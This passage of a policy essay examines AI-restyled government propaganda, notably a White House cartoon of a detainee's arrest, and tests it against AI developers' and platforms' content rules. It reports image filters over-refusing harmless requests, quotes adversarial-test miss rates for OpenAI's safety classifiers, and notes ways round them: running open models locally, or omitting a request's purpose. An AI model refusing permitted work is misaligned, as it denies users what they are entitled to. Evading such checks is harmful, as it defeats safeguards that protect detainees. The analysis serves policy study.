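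Researchers sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and whether the picture flatters or attacks the politician.

- A *soft fake* is obvious and flattering, such as India's prime minister with religious iconography or added muscles.
- An *auth fake* is flattering but hides the AI, such as a candidate's authorized speech dubbed into another language.
- A *deep roast* is obvious and hostile, such as opposition leaders face-swapped into a Bollywood scene.
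- A *deepfake*, in their narrower use of the word, is hostile and hides the AI.

Participants had expected mostly hostile, hidden uses but saw few examples. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, said of one picture that his team had "purposefully made it more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was not real, and he thought that people who understood the message would not care. An influencer who had once been arrested said the experience had made him more careful about facts. Others worried about losing work if clients found out that they had deceived people.

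Under this scheme, the Israeli army's soldiers are a soft fake, the Basora-Gonzalez cartoon is a deep roast, and Levy Armstrong's altered photograph is a deepfake. But a politician mocked in a deep roast sought power and has a platform from which to reply. A detainee hasn't sought power and has no such platform, so we can't tell from the scheme whether mocking her is more acceptable when the image is obviously fake.

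The Indian makers are also cautious because a marketing firm can lose its clients and an influencer can go to jail. A government may not face such consequences. Dorr's posts suggest that anger from opponents does the White House little harm. Anger from supporters may do more, though the evidence here is a single case involving religion. New Lines reports that Trump posted the picture of himself as a Christ-like healer on his own account on 13 April 2026, and deleted it after conservatives joined the critics and called it blasphemous.

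Daepp and colleagues also noticed that AI pictures from a recent border conflict in India contained cartoon blood at most. One would expect this if image generators block realistic gore. A rule against graphic violence may therefore steer propagandists towards the softened style that critics of the arrest cartoon dislike. The researchers heard from technologists who got round such limits by running open models on their own machines.

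The team's interviews can show why people make these pictures, but not how the pictures affect viewers, because the team didn't test any. Most participants were experts, and none were makers in Taiwan. An Indian consultant's belief that cartoonish images persuade people helps explain the consultant's choices, but it doesn't show that the images are persuasive.

### Propaganda that a government does not have to post

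A state can also benefit from memes it never publishes. Smirnova and Makhortykh (2026), in *Strong men create good memes*, studied 31 Russian far-right Telegram channels from the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 to November 2025. They downloaded 404,013 images, used software to detect human faces in 136,984 of them, and then used it to identify five politicians. After removing duplicates, they had 2,783 images of Vladimir Putin, 2,207 of Trump, 1,912 of Volodymyr Zelensky, 837 of Joe Biden and 513 of Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president.

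A second program turned each image into a list of numbers describing its appearance, and a third grouped images with similar numbers. This produced 115 groups for Putin and 27 for Medvedev, for example. One researcher looked through every group and judged whether its main theme made the politician seem a legitimate or illegitimate leader.

The memes depicted Putin as a commander, a statesman and sometimes the God-Emperor of the science-fiction game *Warhammer 40,000*. Others showed him gently holding cats, koalas and capybaras, which the researchers read as making him seem caring. Zelensky appeared as a clown, a drug addict or a dog, and Ukrainians as pigs. Medvedev was shown as a drunk who says extreme things, which let the channels enjoy the extremism without associating it with Putin. Jokes at Putin's expense were uncommon and did not challenge his right to rule.

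Russian officials also use dehumanizing language about Ukrainians, but official media rarely print images as extreme as these. Smirnova and Makhortykh conclude that the channels act as informal partners of the state by turning its message into jokes and pushing it further. The pro-Iranian Lego videos may work similarly. If so, a rule based only on whether the user is a government would miss some of the material most useful to governments.

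The Russian results have several limitations. The researchers chose the first channels from their own knowledge and found others by following reposts, so the 31 channels may be more alike than Russian far-right channels in general. Face-detection software could also discard drawings and animal caricatures, which are the images closest to restyling. The memes are also mostly about leaders, unlike the arrest cartoon, which is about someone with no power.

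Political groups in democracies also use cute images to attack opponents. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026) examined posts from Taiwan's Bluebird protests, where supporters circulated AI pictures of animals and plants, including a hybrid of a bird and a deer. Some pictures mocked opponents as toads, after a nickname that began with a post by the legislative caucus of the Democratic Progressive Party. The paper describes this as hiding toxic content in cute images. The animals were invented, so the pictures provide little evidence about redrawing a real victim.

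### Counting the posts

By October 2025, the White House's X account had published at least 14 posts involving AI since Trump returned to office, according to PolitiFact, or roughly three every two months. The count leaves out Trump's own account and covers every use of AI, including pictures that flatter the president.

Pew Research Center did a larger study of official posts, covering 30 federal X accounts. Of these, 27 belonged to cabinet-level agencies and some of their subdivisions, and the other three to the White House, its "rapid response" team and the Department of Government Efficiency. The study compared likes and reposts in the last year of the Biden administration with those in the first year of Trump's second term. GovExec's *Federal agencies are getting more attention on social media* (2026) reports that posts from most agencies drew more of both on average under Trump, as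 well as more criticism.

The memes may not have caused this rise, because a change of administration changes almost everything else, including the news, the policies and who follows federal agencies. The Labor Department, which doesn't handle deportations, also saw a significant rise. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to compare posts from the same account in the same weeks, about similar arrests, with and without a joke. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, or a count of how many official posts restyle real people in custody.

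### Four explanations of how the posts work

Most explanations of why governments publish such material begin with the outrage it provokes. Ryan Milner, who studies internet culture at the College of Charleston, told NPR that making people "freak out and cry foul" is part of the point. Audrey Halversen, a political communication scholar at the University of Michigan, said in NDTV's review of the administration's first year of memes that provoking opponents drives attention. Henry, the Republican consultant, supports the strategy and agreed that a fierce reaction helps a post spread.

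The figures are consistent with this. Only one American in ten follows DHS on social media, but YouGov found that 35% often or sometimes see its posts. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to follow the department (18% against 11%), yet both are about equally likely to see its posts. Angry reposts, friendly ones, news coverage or X's recommendations could explain why the posts reach so many people who don't follow DHS. Outrage also isn't the only way to get attention. During the Bluebird protests, posts with real photographs that referred to Taiwan spread significantly further.

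A second explanation, with better evidence, is that the posts are meant to amuse supporters. Milner said that they appeal to people who enjoy irreverence and cruelty. YouGov found that Republicans approved of every DHS post it tested, including the grim jokes, which fits this explanation. The Russian memes fit it too, since many make sense only to people who already know the references. But a Republican may approve of a joke about deportation mainly because they approve of deportation, rather than because they find the joke funny.

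Calling a post a joke may also protect the people who publish it. David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell, thought the White House called Levy Armstrong's altered photograph a "meme" to present it as humour and so shield itself from criticism. The exchange with CBS News is direct evidence that officials use the word this way, since they gave it in answer to a factual question. It is less clear that the tactic works, because journalists reported the alteration anyway and the label has not made the department's memes popular. The label may be more useful to supporters, who can repeat it when a friend objects.

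The last explanation is that repeated jokes make force seem normal. Ramesh Srinivasan of UCLA told Huamani that official AI posts give other powerful people permission to share unlabelled AI content. Smirnova and Makhortykh believe that humour makes extreme rhetoric easier to circulate and accept. These predictions are reasonable, and the Russian archive shows that such jokes continued through years of war, but that isn't evidence that anyone's standards have changed.

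### Why popularity does not show persuasion

The Iranian embassy's picture of Jesus punching Trump had more than 17 million views within 24 hours, but it may not have changed anyone's mind. A view may last less than a second, and one person can account for several. A like usually comes from someone who already agreed, and a repost may come from a critic condemning the post.

Surveys of viewers have a related problem. Suppose that 60% of people who saw an official cartoon supported mass deportation, compared with 45% of people who had not seen it. The gap of 15 points has two parts:

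gap = effect of seeing the cartoon + difference that was already there

If people who supported deportation were already more likely to come across the cartoon, the second part could be the full 15 points, and the cartoon's effect would be zero. The second part could even be larger than 15, which would mean the cartoon made some viewers less supportive of deportation. Researchers can separate the two parts by randomly choosing who sees the cartoon, or by tracking the same people from before they saw it and allowing for whatever else happened in the meantime.

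Alpert, who worked in the Biden-Harris administration before beginning a doctorate on AI and democracy, argues that the most effective AI propaganda gives people who already hold a view "a new ally in their fight" and isn't meant to change minds. The New Lines essay similarly suggests that many people share the pro-Iranian videos because they want them to be true. Neither essay has data on audiences, but if their argument is right, counting converts would underestimate the posts' effect, since existing supporters might become more active even if their number doesn't grow.

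By August 2025, many DHS posts were promoting its drive to hire more immigration officers, according to NPR. If jokes about arrests attract applicants who enjoy such jokes, the posts could affect how officers treat detainees even if public opinion doesn't change. DHS could test this by randomly assigning some cities a joke ad and others a plain notice, then comparing who applied and, later, how many complaints the new officers received.

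## What AI developers and social platforms already forbid

AI developers and social platforms have had to write rules without waiting for experiments on official memes. The rules show which harms companies have been willing to name, though they aren't evidence that a picture does harm. Developers' rules mostly cover deception, sexual images and gore. Rules against enjoying someone's suffering are easier to find on social platforms. The law on displaying prisoners predates both developers' and platforms' rules.

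### OpenAI's turn away from blanket refusals

Joanne Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) came out the same week as the White House's cartoon. Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, described a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. Jang thought employees of AI labs should not decide what other people may create. They had often caught themselves asking whether anyone needed better tools for making memes, since memes can hurt people. Jang came to think this was the wrong question, because it requires small everyday pleasures to be justified against hypothetical worst cases.

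For offensive content, the staff asked whether their discomfort came from personal taste or from a potential for real-world harm. The model had previously refused to make a person in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or Asian. The test works well for those requests, but it doesn't settle the arrest cartoon, because people disagree about whether a government's mockery of a prisoner is itself a real-world harm. People who accept Waldron's account of dignity will say it is, while those who count only measurable effects on viewers will want evidence that nobody has yet collected.

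OpenAI also let anyone the model could depict ask to be left out, rather than deciding for itself who was important enough to be protected as a public figure. This mainly helps famous people, whose faces a model may have learned in training. A user who uploads a photograph of an unknown woman supplies her face, so the model can depict her without having learned it. Basora-Gonzalez was also in custody when the cartoon appeared, two days after the image generator's release, so she could hardly have made a request in time.

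Jang's discussion of children is more relevant. OpenAI chose stronger protections whenever a decision involved younger users, so the company already accepts that some people need extra care because of their position. People in custody could be another such group. But a model can often guess from a photograph that someone is a child. Prisoners are harder to identify, because a person in handcuffs may also be an actor or a guest at a costume party.

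OpenAI has also said it generally allows violence in artistic contexts. That makes sense for war comics and history books, but it means an artistic style counts in a request's favour. Critics of the White House cartoon objected to the style because it made the arrest look harmless.

### A consent rule that almost everyone breaks

OpenAI's guidance *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) contains the strictest relevant rule. Users may not edit a picture of any real person "without their explicit consent", or create pictures to impersonate, harass, intimidate or otherwise harm the person shown.

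Taken literally, the consent rule forbids the White House cartoon unless Basora-Gonzalez agreed to it, and nobody has suggested that she did. It also forbids a user from turning a wedding photograph into a watercolour without every guest's consent. OpenAI presumably does not want that, since its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes as an improvement the model's ability to change a picture's style while keeping more of its details. If most ordinary users break a rule, they can learn little from it about when the company will act.

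Consent is also a poor test when the person depicted is under arrest. An officer who asks a handcuffed woman whether the agency may publish a cartoon of her has considerable power over what happens to her next. A developer that accepted a signed consent form from the agency might approve the pictures that critics find most objectionable.

Part of the guidance is out of date because it covers the feed of Sora, a video app that has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI's current general rules, *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November. They include a narrower rule against using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". That rule covers the tears added to Nekima Levy Armstrong's photograph but not an obvious cartoon.

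The same policies forbid "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation", but they don't define harassment or mention mocking someone's suffering. The July 2025 guidance lists content that glorifies terrorism, so OpenAI has a rule about how a picture presents violence, but it hasn't written one for force used by a state.

Three other clauses are about politics and government. One forbids political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Another forbids using the services to interfere with people's exercise of their human rights. The third requires OpenAI's review and approval for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes". According to the company's changelog, the approval requirements for law enforcement date from a revision announced in October 2026.

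The approval rule could also cover images like the arrest cartoon, because supporters defended the cartoon as a deterrent, and deterring unlawful immigration is a law enforcement purpose. OpenAI probably wrote the rule with police work in mind, since its policies go on to discuss the use of force, surveillance and human judgement in high-stakes decisions. OpenAI also says that it may require written terms for approved uses and that it considers a partner's safeguards. It could therefore give an immigration agency access on the condition that the agency not use the service to ridicule detainees. This condition would not depend on the model identifying the user, but a press officer could still get round it by using a personal account.

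### What OpenAI asks of the model itself

OpenAI's usage policies set rules for people, while a separate document, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some of the Spec's rules are hard limits that neither users nor developers can override. These rules cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and attempts to undermine the order of authority among instructions. Other rules are defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else.

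A user's request can override the rule against abuse. If a user asks the model to roast them, for instance, it should generally do so. That case is easy because the user has agreed to be insulted, whereas a detainee has not agreed to be the subject of a user's joke. A developer that wanted to protect the detainee would have to make clear that users can waive the rule for themselves but not for other people.

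Another provision of the Spec makes a refusal less likely. The first version, from 2024, instructed the model not to refuse to transform or analyse material the user supplied, and to assume the user had the right to supply it. Later versions kept this exception with some limits, for example on content a model must never produce. The reasoning is easiest to see with text, since someone who asks for a translation of a hateful letter already has the letter and may need to show it to the police.

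Like translation, restyling puts the user's material into another form. But a charming style can add an attitude that the photograph didn't have, whereas a faithful translation keeps the writer's attitude. The nearest equivalent in text would be turning a news report about an arrest into a limerick that mocks the arrested woman. Few people would call that a translation, even if the facts stayed the same. A developer could therefore keep the exception for faithful transformations and still treat added ridicule as new content.

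The exception has probably survived in some form. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the main changes to the Spec in September, October and December 2025, and none of these is about transforming a user's material. On 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that OpenAI had reorganized the document around five values. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in both philosophy and practice.

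"Care", one of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec, might help a detainee. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. A cartoon of a woman weeping in handcuffs plainly affects her. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and that usually means the intent of the person giving the instructions. The revision also removed a section called "Love humanity", which Mowshowitz thought OpenAI should have given more authority.

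Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An accurate cartoon of a convicted woman's arrest is a difficult case. OpenAI concedes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, intent or plans for the result, and gives this as a reason to write specific rules. Such rules make a model more efficient and predictable, even where it might have worked out the right behaviour with enough research and thought.

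### Google, Midjourney, xAI and Anthropic

OpenAI put the Spec in the public domain in 2025 (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*), so other developers may copy or adapt it. The large ones have written their own rules, which differ a good deal in how they treat ridicule.

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, forbids harassing, bullying, abusing or insulting other people. On a strict reading, that covers both the arrest cartoon and any unkind caricature of a senator. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, and for cases in which the public benefit outweighs the harm. Under these exceptions, Google could accept or reject a government's claim that its arrest cartoon benefits the public, or a cartoonist's claim that the caricature is art.

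Midjourney's community guidelines forbid gore, as well as pictures and prompts that are inherently disrespectful, aggressive or abusive. The word "inherently" makes the arrest cartoon hard to classify, because a protester could put the same picture on a placard, and a reviewer who looked only at the picture might reasonably see nothing abusive in it.

The acceptable use policy that xAI published in 2025 is short and stays close to existing law. It forbids defaming people, violating their privacy or their right to control publicity about themselves, and making pornographic pictures of them. xAI's Grok chatbot later caused a scandal when users had it undress people in photographs. In January 2026 X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. That restriction applies even if nobody mistakes the picture for a real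 photograph, so developers have already accepted that an edit can wrong someone without deceiving anyone. It is also much easier to apply than a rule about mockery, because revealing clothing is visible in the picture.

The closest match is Anthropic's usage policy, in the version effective September 2025, which forbids using the company's models to shame or humiliate individuals or to celebrate their suffering. The clause on celebrating suffering doesn't require gore, a false claim or repeated contact, so it could cover a cartoon that invites people to enjoy a detainee's tears. The policy also forbids promoting or trivializing graphic violence, but that clause would not cover the cartoon, because an ordinary handcuffing isn't graphic.

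This example has limited practical reach because people use Anthropic's model, Claude, mainly for text and code. The rule would more often apply to the caption of an arrest cartoon, or to a prompt meant for another company's image model. And if Anthropic enforced the clause literally, Claude could not help anyone write a gleeful song about a tyrant's death. Even so, Anthropic was able to forbid the enjoyment of someone's pain within its rules on bullying and harassment, without a separate harm category for restyling or propaganda.

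### Meta's rule against enjoying suffering

Meta similarly removes "sadistic remarks" about pictures of people or animals suffering, under its standard on violent and graphic content. The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions, examined how the company applied this rule in a 2022 case from Nigeria. Meta's instructions to its reviewers covered remarks that take pleasure in someone's suffering or humiliation, including humorous remarks, hashtags and emojis.

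That is close to the complaint about the White House cartoon, especially since it includes humiliation. But the Nigerian case also shows how easily a company can misjudge tone. An Instagram user had posted a video of the aftermath of an attack on a church in Owo, with hashtags about gunfire and airsoft, a game played with replica guns. Meta treated the hashtags as mockery of the victims. A majority of the Board thought the user was raising awareness and had added the hashtags to reach more people, and it told Meta to restore the video behind a warning screen.

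Meta's rule also depends on separating a photograph of someone suffering from what the user wrote about it. With a restyled arrest, the joke can be in the drawing itself. The White House added the cartoon to its earlier post, and a moderator who looked only for a cruel sentence or a laughing emoji might have found nothing to remove. To cover restyling, Meta would have to treat the choice of style as a remark, and its reviewers would have to interpret drawings as well as captions.

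A 2023 decision concerned a Facebook user in Iraq who posted a photograph of a woman with bruises on her face and body. The caption joked that her husband had beaten her over a spelling mistake, playing on the similar-looking Arabic words for "veil" and "donkey", and said she got what she deserved. The woman was a Syrian activist whose picture had circulated before. Users reported the post, but Meta closed the reports without anyone reviewing them. After the Board took up the case, Meta agreed that the post broke its rule against mocking someone's serious physical injury.

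The Board overturned Meta's original decision to leave the post up, but noted that the harassment rule applied only because people could identify the woman. The rule would not have covered a similar joke about an unidentifiable or fictional victim, although such a joke could make violence against women seem just as normal. The Board therefore asked Meta for a rule against praising, justifying, celebrating or mocking gender-based violence.

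AI developers face much the same gap with the "Alligator Alcatraz" picture. Their decision is harder than the Board's, because lawful arrest is a legitimate public policy and wife-beating is not. A rule against celebrating lawful arrests would take a side in an argument that voters are entitled to have.

The third decision shows that a broad ban on drawings of force can remove criticism of the police. In September 2020 a Colombian Facebook user posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers kicking a person on the ground and beating them with batons, and replaced the official wording with a phrase meaning "baton and kick". Meta removed it sixteen months later, because someone had added the cartoon to a bank of forbidden images and software had found a match. 215 users appealed against removals of the picture and 98% of them won, yet Meta left it in the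 bank until the Board took the case in 2022.

Critics might have said that this cartoon made a joke of police violence, but the Board considered it legitimate political criticism. It targeted the police, who had the power, and the person being beaten was invented. A rule that banned only comic drawings of officers using force would be more likely to block this cartoon than the White House one, which has no blood in it. The case also suggests that developers should not use a list of forbidden arrest pictures to block every copy, since critics would need to reproduce the official picture to attack it.

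### Prisoners of war

The rules on prisoners of war are the clearest example of companies limiting what governments may show. In April 2022, during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Twitter said it would require government and state-affiliated media accounts to remove pictures and videos of prisoners of war. Other accounts would have to remove them only if they were shared abusively, for instance to insult the prisoners or take pleasure in their suffering. Twitter made exceptions for compelling public interest.

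The rule applied to Ukraine as well as Russia. Ukrainian authorities had been publishing videos of captured Russian soldiers, and in March 2022 Human Rights Watch asked them to stop. A developer that wants to treat different governments alike could learn from this, because the side with more public sympathy also had something to gain from showing its prisoners.

Twitter's rule barred state accounts from showing prisoners, even respectfully, but let private accounts show them as long as they didn't gloat. This is close to what many critics of the arrest cartoon would want from AI developers. But Twitter knew which accounts belonged to governments because it had labelled them. An image model usually receives a picture and an instruction with no way to identify who sent them.

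Twitter's rule and a similar one at Meta both draw on Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention, which requires the power holding prisoners of war to protect them against "insults and public curiosity". The wording goes back to a 1929 convention, which an American military commission applied after the Second World War when it convicted Kurt Maelzer, the German commander in Rome, of parading several hundred captured British and American soldiers through the city in 1944. The Germans had photographed and filmed the march for propaganda. The conviction did not require proof that the pictures were false or that they had changed any Italian's opinion of the Allies.

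The parallel with the arrest cartoon is strong in one respect. Article 13 rests on the idea that captors owe a prisoner protection from being made a spectacle, whatever she did before her capture. Even a prisoner suspected of war crimes keeps that protection. White House officials answered criticism of the cartoon by pointing to Basora-Gonzalez's conviction, but by the same reasoning, her conviction would not justify it.

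The comparison is weaker in other respects. Prisoners of war are usually held for belonging to the enemy's forces, not for wrongdoing, so the public has less interest in each one's case. Publicity can also endanger their families at home. The Fourth Geneva Convention applies the same words to civilians held by an enemy or occupying power, but the United States was not at war with the Dominican Republic, and neither convention covers an immigration arrest in Philadelphia.

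Meta forbids revealing the identity of prisoners of war during an armed conflict. The Oversight Board considered this rule in 2023, after a Facebook page that documented alleged Azerbaijani war crimes posted a video of Azerbaijani soldiers pulling wounded Armenian soldiers from rubble. At least one Armenian's face was visible, and someone shouted abuse at a prisoner. Meta left the video up with a warning screen because it decided that the public interest outweighed the risk to the prisoners, and the Board agreed.

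The video included the captors' insults, but the page published them as evidence against the captors. A rule against showing prisoners at all would also have protected their abusers. The Board's decision supports an exception for exposing mistreatment, but it offers less guidance on restyling, because documenting abuse normally requires unaltered footage.

The United Nations' minimum rules for the treatment of prisoners, known as the Nelson Mandela Rules, apply more closely to civilian prisoners but are not binding. They call for prisoners who are being moved to be exposed to public view as little as possible and protected from insult, curiosity and publicity. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified, requires humane treatment and respect for the dignity of everyone deprived of liberty. This requirement is general enough that a critic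 could argue that ridicule disrespects a detainee's dignity, while an official could argue that it is about conditions in prison.

### Showing a suspect in handcuffs

Article 5 of EU Directive 2016/343 requires member states to take appropriate measures so that authorities don't present suspects as guilty, in court or in public, by physically restraining them. Officers may still use restraints for security, or to stop someone from escaping or contacting other people. The rule reflects the view that an accurate picture of a suspect in handcuffs can lead people to conclude more than the authorities have proved.

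That reasoning fits Levy Armstrong better than Basora-Gonzalez. Levy Armstrong had not been tried when the White House published a picture of her arrest. Basora-Gonzalez's drug conviction was years old, and the directive doesn't stop officials from calling a convicted person guilty. Her charge of re-entering the country was still pending, though, so a picture of her in restraints could raise the same concern. The reasoning also concerns how officers physically treat a suspect in public, and a drawing made two weeks later is more like an official statement, which another article of the directive covers.

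Article 5 protects the presumption of innocence only until a final conviction. Anyone who objects to turning a convicted woman's tears into a joke must therefore appeal to her dignity rather than her right to a fair trial.

An American case comes closer to the idea that the state shouldn't add humiliation to an arrest. *Lauro v. Charles* (2000) concerned John Lauro, a doorman whom New York police had arrested on suspicion of burglary. After a television station took an interest, a detective led him out of the police station in handcuffs, drove him around the block and walked him back in so a crew could film him. The federal appeals court for New York held that this walk violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures because it made the arrest more humiliating and served no legitimate law enforcement purpose. The detective escaped liability because the law was unclear at the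 time.

The cartoon resembles the drive around the block. Officers had already arrested Basora-Gonzalez, and the government had already announced the arrest with photographs, so the drawing showed the public her in handcuffs again without any need. But Lauro's constitutional claim depended on officers physically moving him for the camera. Whoever made the cartoon did nothing to Basora-Gonzalez's body, so a court would probably not call the cartoon a seizure.

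The same court limited its ruling three years later, in *Caldarola v. County of Westchester*. A county had filmed its own corrections officers after arresting them for disability fraud, and had given the film to the press. The judges allowed this because the county had legitimate reasons to inform the public and deter others. Some supporters of the arrest cartoon also defended it as a deterrent, but they would have to explain why a plain film or photograph could not deter people just as well.

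### The arrest cartoon, clause by clause

Suppose a White House press officer today uploads a photograph of Basora-Gonzalez weeping and asks for a charming, comic version to publish. The table shows how the written rules would apply to the finished cartoon, but not how reliably anyone enforces them.

| Rule | How it applies to the cartoon | Does the cartoon break it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no harassment | It ridicules one identifiable woman in custody | Arguably |
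| OpenAI: no defamation | The arrest, the tears and the conviction are real | No |
| OpenAI: no confusing use of a likeness | Nobody would take it for a photograph | No |
| OpenAI: no political campaigning | It promotes a policy, but no candidate or vote | Probably not |
| OpenAI: approval for law enforcement purposes | Publicity meant to deter might count | Unclear |
| OpenAI, July 2025: no editing without consent | She apparently never agreed | Yes, if read literally |
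| Google: no insulting others | It mocks her distress | Probably, unless Google makes an exception |
| Midjourney: nothing inherently disrespectful | The disrespect depends partly on who publishes it | Unclear |
| xAI: no defamation or violation of publicity rights | It is accurate and advertises no product | Probably not |
| Anthropic: no celebrating suffering | It invites people to enjoy her tears | Probably |
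| Meta: no sadistic remarks | The mockery is in the drawing, not in a remark | Unclear |
| Meta: no mocking a serious injury | She has no visible injury | No |
| Twitter, 2022: no prisoners of war on state accounts | A state account published it, but she is a civilian | No |

OpenAI's rules on style don't change the result. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* that in 2025 ChatGPT sometimes refused Ghibli requests even though OpenAI allowed studio styles. A refusal on that ground would have protected the studio, but the press officer could still have asked for another gentle style.

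OpenAI's harassment clause is the most promising of its current grounds for forbidding the cartoon. The target was identifiable and in custody, and Pfeiffer's remark about deporting "even the ones that cry" suggests that her tears were part of the joke. The government also published her image repeatedly, in the photographs, the cartoon and later a yard sign. But people often use "harassment" for messages sent to someone or campaigns to frighten them, and the White House was addressing the public about a criminal case. A reviewer could defend either decision, because OpenAI doesn't say whether one mocking picture counts as harassment or whether the target's being in custody makes it worse.

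A developer could remove much of that doubt by adding one sentence saying that harassment includes ridiculing an identifiable person's distress while they are in custody. It would cover a drawing, a caption or a song, and would apply to Levy Armstrong and Soto-Galeano as well. It would not cover the alligators, the "Magic Deportation Bus" if its passengers were invented, or a solemn picture of a heroic officer. A developer would need a rule about glorifying state force to cover those, and none of the five has one.

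The press officer could also leave out the purpose and the word "comic". The model would then receive only a photograph and an instruction to redraw it as a frame from an animated film, with no sign of who would publish the image or that it was meant to mock anyone. OpenAI's consent rule from July 2025 is the one rule that clearly applies to that request, and it would also stop someone from restyling a holiday picture of a friend.

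## Whether a model can recognize the cases that matter

Any rule on restyling would have to work without a person looking at each picture. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Safety classifiers, separate models that compare requests, uploaded pictures or outputs with written rules, do much of the checking. A classifier can let through a picture that the rules forbid, or cause over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the rules' writers meant to allow.

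### What reaches the filter

When a user restyles a photograph, a classifier can check the written instruction, the photograph and the finished picture. From these it may detect that an officer is handcuffing a woman, that she is crying and that the user wants a cartoon. It usually has no information about who will publish the cartoon, where, or with what caption. It may not be able to tell whether the arrest was real, since a film still can look the same.

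Some of these facts are occasionally available. A user may mention an agency's X account, or ask for a caption in the same conversation, and a company knows which accounts it has sold to government departments. But most people don't explain why they want a picture.

Better image recognition can't solve this problem, because a press officer and a detainee's daughter can send identical requests. The developer must then either give both the same answer or obtain another fact, such as who holds the account.

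### What OpenAI has tested

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (21 April 2026) describes several layers of checks. Classifiers first examine the request and can refuse it before it reaches the image model. A "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, then checks all the text and pictures going into the image model. It also checks the result before the user sees it.

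To test these layers, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. A model graded each result ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
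| Violations that the picture checks caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Further violations that only the prompt check caught | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Violations caught in all | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations missed | 27 | 58 |
| Misses as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Bad pictures got through about as often in both modes, even though the catch rate was lower in thinking mode. OpenAI trained that mode to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture, so there were fewer violations to catch.

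These are good results for the rules OpenAI already had, but the card gives no result for restyling that mocks its subject. If the grader classified a charming cartoon of a real arrest as breaking no rule, the test would have counted it as safe.

The card also doesn't report how many harmless requests the filters blocked. The test couldn't have measured this, because every prompt was meant to cause trouble. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. OpenAI had tracked over-refusal a year earlier in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which came out with the image generator that most people think made the White House cartoon.

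In September 2026 OpenAI published a card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which now checks the uploaded picture and the prompt together for malicious edits. This suits restyling because a news photograph and a request for a cartoon can each be harmless alone. With the main model, 1.09% of adversarial prompts led to the user seeing a forbidden picture, compared with 1.64% for the previous version, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The rate was 0.35% for political content, 0.64% for violence and gore, 1.69% for abuse, and 1.64% for a mixed category that includes compromising depictions of real people.

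None of these categories is specific to ridicule of someone in custody, and the September card again gives no rate for wrongly blocked requests. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer card, for Images 2.6, which also covers safety evaluations.

### Harmless requests that filters block

Users' complaints give some idea of what over-refusal looks like. For *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 1,123 Reddit posts about moderation in creative work with AI. They analysed a random sample of 130 posts and 3,839 comments about six tools, including ChatGPT, Midjourney and Gemini.

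Users of five of the tools complained that filters had blocked harmless requests. One blamed the word "headshot", which can mean a portrait or a shooting. Another had one of four pencil sketches of foxes blocked, and ChatGPT couldn't explain why. A third received so many unjustified warnings that they became afraid to try ideas and stopped using the tool.

Users of all six tools complained that filters ignored context, and they reported trouble with horror stories, historical and educational material, jokes and propaganda. A badly applied rule on restyling arrests could cause the same trouble for a history teacher who wants to show how a government glorified its police.

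Gao and colleagues also read the policies of 14 tools and found that only five clearly described a way to appeal without taking legal action. Most of those appeals were for people with restricted accounts and wouldn't help someone whose picture had been blocked.

Reddit posts show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often, because people tend to post when something has gone wrong. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier, and filters have changed since.

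Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues logged some refusals directly in *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of 13 queer artists using OpenAI's older DALL-E 3. One artist asked for pictures of "intimacy" 24 times and was refused five times. That is a single example, and only a developer can measure over-refusal across all its users.

### Why a rare target produces so many false alarms

The following example uses invented numbers, except for a catch rate borrowed from OpenAI's April test. Suppose that users ask for 1,000,000 photo edits. Of these, 10,000 show real coercion, and 100 of those 10,000 are for official publicity. A filter catches 96.1% of the coercion scenes and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

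- coercion scenes blocked: 10,000 × 0.961 = 9,610
- other edits blocked by mistake: 990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900
- total blocked: 19,510
- official publicity among them: 100 × 0.961 ≈ 96

Only about one block in 203 would stop an official picture. Of the rest, 9,514 would stop other people, including reporters, protesters and detainees' families, from restyling real coercion, and 9,900 would stop edits that don't show coercion at all.

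Even a perfect detector of coercion would block 10,000 edits to stop 100 official ones. That means blocking 99 other people for each press officer, because the rule targets the wrong group.

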